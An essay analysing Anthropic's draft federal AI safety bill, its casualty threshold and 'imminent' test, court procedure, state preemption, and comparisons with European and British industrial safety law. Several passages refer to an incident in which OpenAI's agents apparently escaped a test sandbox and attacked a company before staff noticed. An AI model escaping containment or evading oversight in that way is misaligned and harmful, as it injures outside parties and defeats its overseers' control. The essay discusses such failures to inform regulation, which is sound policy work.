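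Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the company took the figures directly from California law. But that law, SB 53, uses them mainly to determine which risks a developer must assess, while the draft uses them to limit when a government may act. The draft also requires the risk to be "imminent", whereas SB 53 requires it to be "material".

### The number

TechSpot joked that 49 deaths and $999 million in damage apparently weren't a problem. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that other critics accused technology companies of dictating acceptable body counts. Neely's *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (2026) replies that setting a threshold for one government power does not mean smaller harms are acceptable. That is correct, since the families of 40 victims could still sue. But they could sue only after the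 deaths, and the draft bill would have left no other federal agency able to suspend the model beforehand.

Huxiu's *Anthropic被曝向美国国会议员递交前沿AI安全法案草案，拟将叫停前沿模型权力纳入联邦法院程序* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, points out that no publicly disclosed AI incident has met the threshold. This doesn't prove the threshold is too high, because the draft's test is about harm a model could cause in future, and a law meant to prevent catastrophes should apply before the first one.

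To stop OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face breach, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a judge, under the draft, that they were about to cause more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A threshold of $10 million would have made the argument easier, but the department would still have had to show that the damage was imminent.

### The word "imminent"

System A, the invented AI system with a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of killing 10,000 people, could cause 200 times the draft's threshold of 50 casualties. But a judge could hardly call a 1-in-1,000 chance imminent, so the government could probably never stop System A under the draft. Lowering the threshold to one casualty would make no difference.

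"Imminent" is a reasonable test for a tank that is about to burst, but it is harder to apply to a model that gives expert-level help with a pathogen, because the timing of an attack depends on the user. A terrorist might spend a year in a laboratory after last using the model. If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, the government's best chance to prevent misuse is before publication, when perhaps nobody has begun to plan an attack.

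A requirement of imminence also ignores how much worse some disasters are than others. Suppose that delaying a model for a month would cost its developer and users $500 million and prevent any disaster the model would otherwise cause. SB 53's two figures imply that one casualty is as bad as $20 million in damage. On that basis, the delay is worth its cost if the chance of disaster exceeds the level in the last column.

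| Possible disaster | Equivalent damage | Chance that justifies the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 51 casualties | $1.02 billion | 49% |
| 10,000 deaths | $200 billion | 0.25% |

The government should therefore act on a probability about 200 times lower when the disaster could kill 10,000 people. A court that required the same probability in both cases would set it too high for the larger disaster or too low for the smaller one.

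### The court procedure

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to make its own detailed case for blocking a model, separate from the evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to either the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Congress could correct that imbalance by adding one clause.

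It would be harder to make sure the department had evidence to present. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI expects them to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, adds that the evaluator a developer picks would probably be the government's only source of information inside the company. If that evaluator missed a danger, the department would have little evidence to take to court, whatever the casualty threshold.

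Cimino compared the procedure to American law on urgent workplace and chemical dangers. Workplace law lets the labor secretary ask a federal court to stop an imminent danger, but a threat of death or serious harm to one worker is enough. A judge can also issue a temporary order of up to five days without notifying the employer first. The comparison therefore supports using a court, but not requiring 50 casualties.

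Mowshowitz also objects to the comparison, because he sees workplace accidents as ordinary dangers that regulators can weigh against benefits, whereas a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He wants the government to be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards.

### State law and the FRONTIER Act

The draft would override state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights. According to Hashim, it would override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that getting a court order against a frontier model would probably be harder than under existing law.

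Critics mostly compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that would override state AI laws, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her to join him.

The FRONTIER Act would also override the three states' frontier laws. Unlike Anthropic's draft, it sets standards or licensing requirements for evaluators and does not specifically stop states from suspending dangerous models. Hashim considers the FRONTIER Act much stronger overall, though he prefers Anthropic's provisions on company security, containment failures and the use of AI to automate AI research. None of the differences he describes involves the casualty figure.

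Hashim also criticises the draft for being rigid. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, and the states could no longer fill the gap. Only Congress could strengthen the rules, so a poorly chosen number might stay in force for years.

### Anthropic's defence and its later position

Cimino said the draft turned *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework Anthropic published in June, into legislative language, but did not include everything the company wanted. In the framework, Anthropic opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed a federal law at least as strong as its proposal.

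He defended the blocking procedure as a safeguard against abuse of a substantial power, but accepted that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He also said it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". His firmest promise was to revise the wording on state law to make clear that states would keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model.

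Anthropic does not appear to have published a revised bill, but its chief executive has since described a different approach. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes letting the government block the training, internal use or commercial release of a model that presents "an unacceptable risk to the public". Government agencies or organisations they license would test the models, which addresses the complaint about evaluators who certify themselves. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) quotes a passage saying that federal law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling".

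This blocking principle sets no casualty figure and does not require the risk to be imminent. It calls for a "well-defined administrative process", which suggests that an agency, rather than a court, would decide first. On 7 December Amodei said that he had not read the October draft and that his team had exceeded its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He also said that Anthropic's regulatory position had not changed.

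The new wording avoids an arbitrary number, but someone must still decide what is "unacceptable". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports giving the government this power but thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable, given the state of the science. He still thinks this is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own products.

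Both proposals go well beyond what Anthropic wanted in 2024. In a letter about SB 1047, quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, the company preferred "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement". It asked California to focus on holding companies responsible for catastrophes that had already happened.

### Casualty numbers that limit liability

A casualty figure can also limit a developer's liability after a disaster. Illinois SB 3444, as introduced in 2026, would shield a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms", defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The shield would apply only if the developer did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety protocol and a transparency report.

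Under such a rule, a developer could face ordinary negligence claims if its carelessness killed 99 people but might escape them if it killed 100. A higher threshold would narrow the shield, so developers would have a reason to want a lower one. They would want a higher threshold in a law that limits when the government can block a model.

Unlike the Illinois bill's threshold, the Price-Anderson Act's threshold makes it easier for victims to claim after a sufficiently serious nuclear accident. American nuclear law also caps liability, but it combines the cap with compulsory insurance and a compensation fund that reactor operators pay into. Supporters of a shield could cite that cap and argue that one AI catastrophe might bankrupt a company, but a shield without a fund would leave victims to bear the loss.

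Cimino said the threshold in Anthropic's draft would not free companies from liability. Amodei argues in his November essay that companies should be responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have followed every AI safety law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

### How Europe closes a chemical plant

Under Article 19 of Seveso III, the European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), authorities must prohibit the use of a plant, or any part of it, if the operator's measures to prevent and limit major accidents are seriously deficient. They may also prohibit its use if the operator fails to submit required information on time. The operator can appeal either prohibition.

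The directive also puts the burden of proof on the operator, whereas under Anthropic's draft the Commerce Department would have to prove that a model was dangerous. This matters most when nobody can tell whether a model is safe. The model would then stay on the market under the draft, but an authority applying a rule like Seveso's could keep it off.

The operator of a new upper-tier plant must submit its safety report before the plant starts up, and the authority can prohibit the start-up. The operator must also review the report before any modification that could significantly affect the danger. An equivalent rule for AI might require a developer to update its safety report before giving an existing model access to laboratory equipment.

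Britain's workplace inspectors can act even faster. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, an inspector who believes that an activity involves a risk of serious personal injury can order it to stop immediately. The employer can appeal to a tribunal, but the order normally stays in force in the meantime. Mowshowitz's preference for stopping a model first and arguing later therefore has a long-standing precedent in industrial law.

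The Hugging Face breach shows how a test based on safeguards could work for AI. In June 2026 an inspector could have checked whether the sandbox had a route to the internet, whether staff would notice an escape, and how quickly they could shut the agents down. The inspector could hardly have predicted which company OpenAI's agents would attack or what the attack would cost. OpenAI took nine or ten days to find evidence of the escape. A regulator that discovered these weaknesses beforehand could have required OpenAI to fix them before continuing the hacking tests, while leaving ChatGPT available to the public.

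An AI law could use tests of a model's abilities to decide which developers need strong safeguards, much as Seveso III uses the tonnage of dangerous substances. Inspectors would still have to think about harm, because the necessary safeguards depend on what could go wrong. They would need to know that a serious cyberattack was possible, but not whether it would cause 45 casualties or 55.

### Standards and inspectors

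An inspector at a chlorine plant can compare its tanks and alarms with established engineering standards. AI has few agreed standards, and policymakers have often left developing them until last. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds this problem in a federal framework that OpenAI proposed. OpenAI gave far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on how to measure risk, define thresholds or set up the organisations that assess developers.

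Regulators could begin with safeguards that are fairly easy to check, such as isolated test environments, protected model weights, activity logs that agents cannot alter, and a shutdown procedure that staff have practised. They could write standards for these without first agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is.

It is much harder to check whether a model would pursue harmful goals when nobody was watching. If the law required developers to prove that it would not, and no accepted test existed, the law could effectively ban the most capable models. Lifland would welcome a pause in AI research and development, but Amodei considers one infeasible and undesirable. A legislature that copied Seveso III's burden of proof would have to settle this disagreement openly, because the rule could stop development.

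Lifland also doubts that blocking models until their safeguards improve is the best way to slow AI development. He prefers limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Enforcing such a limit would require less judgement about whether a safeguard was good enough, but it would not show whether a particular sandbox was secure. A government could limit computing power and also block models with inadequate safeguards.

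Inspectors would need enough expertise to find weaknesses that a developer had missed, and enough access to look for them. Amodei proposes requiring developers to accept evaluators who work inside the company with roughly the same access as employees. This is feasible with only a handful of developers. But if a government could stop a model based on those findings, the developer should not choose the evaluators or decide whether to renew their contracts.

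### The case for a high bar

Anthropic has good reason to fear arbitrary orders. In June it was fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted as a supply chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Huxiu reports that the dispute began when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for surveillance and lethal weapons, and suggests this is why the draft stops other agencies from suspending a model. That month, the Trump administration also issued an export control order that led Anthropic to take its Mythos and Fable 5 models offline. Even Mowshowitz, who wants a stronger blocking power, calls that method "terrible" and would prefer a formal procedure that companies could quickly challenge.

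A casualty threshold offers some protection against such abuse. An official who wanted to punish a company would have to explain to a judge how its model could hurt more than 50 people. Phrases such as "unacceptable risk" and "seriously deficient" leave more room for a pretext. Neely also credits Anthropic for proposing a test that a court could enforce, which he considers far more useful than voluntary principles.

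Before a disaster there are no casualties to count, so a judge applying a casualty threshold would have to choose between the government's forecast and the developer's. A court could instead test a fact that both sides can investigate, such as whether a sandbox is connected to the internet. A law could also guard against abuse by requiring published standards and written reasons, and by making an emergency order expire within days unless a judge extended it.

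### Why reporting and intervention need different tests

A low casualty threshold suits incident reporting, but using one to decide when a government may stop a model could be disastrous, because a mistaken order could take a useful model away from millions of people. If one linked injury were enough, a government could block almost any popular chatbot, since some of its billion users are hurt every day for unrelated reasons.

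A high threshold may prevent unjustified blocking orders, but if it also determines what developers report, the government will not learn about the smaller failures it would need as evidence to justify an order. Anthropic's draft would override state reporting laws, so the Commerce Department's ability to justify an order would depend partly on how good the federal reporting rules are.

The amount of evidence should also depend on how much an order would disrupt. One possible arrangement, based on the industrial examples, would be:

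| Government action | Cost of a mistake | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Require a report | A few hours of staff time | An important safeguard failed, even if nobody was hurt |
| Pause one test or feature for a few days | Delayed research or a temporary loss of service | An inspector finds a serious deficiency |
| Keep a model off the market for months | Large losses for the developer and users | The developer has not fixed the deficiency, and a court or tribunal confirms the order |

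None of these tests would cover a model that met every safety standard but was already helping someone carry out an attack. To stop it, the government would need a separate emergency power based on predicted harm. Even then, a minimum of 50 casualties would be strange, because officials with good evidence that a model was about to help kill 20 people should be able to stop it.
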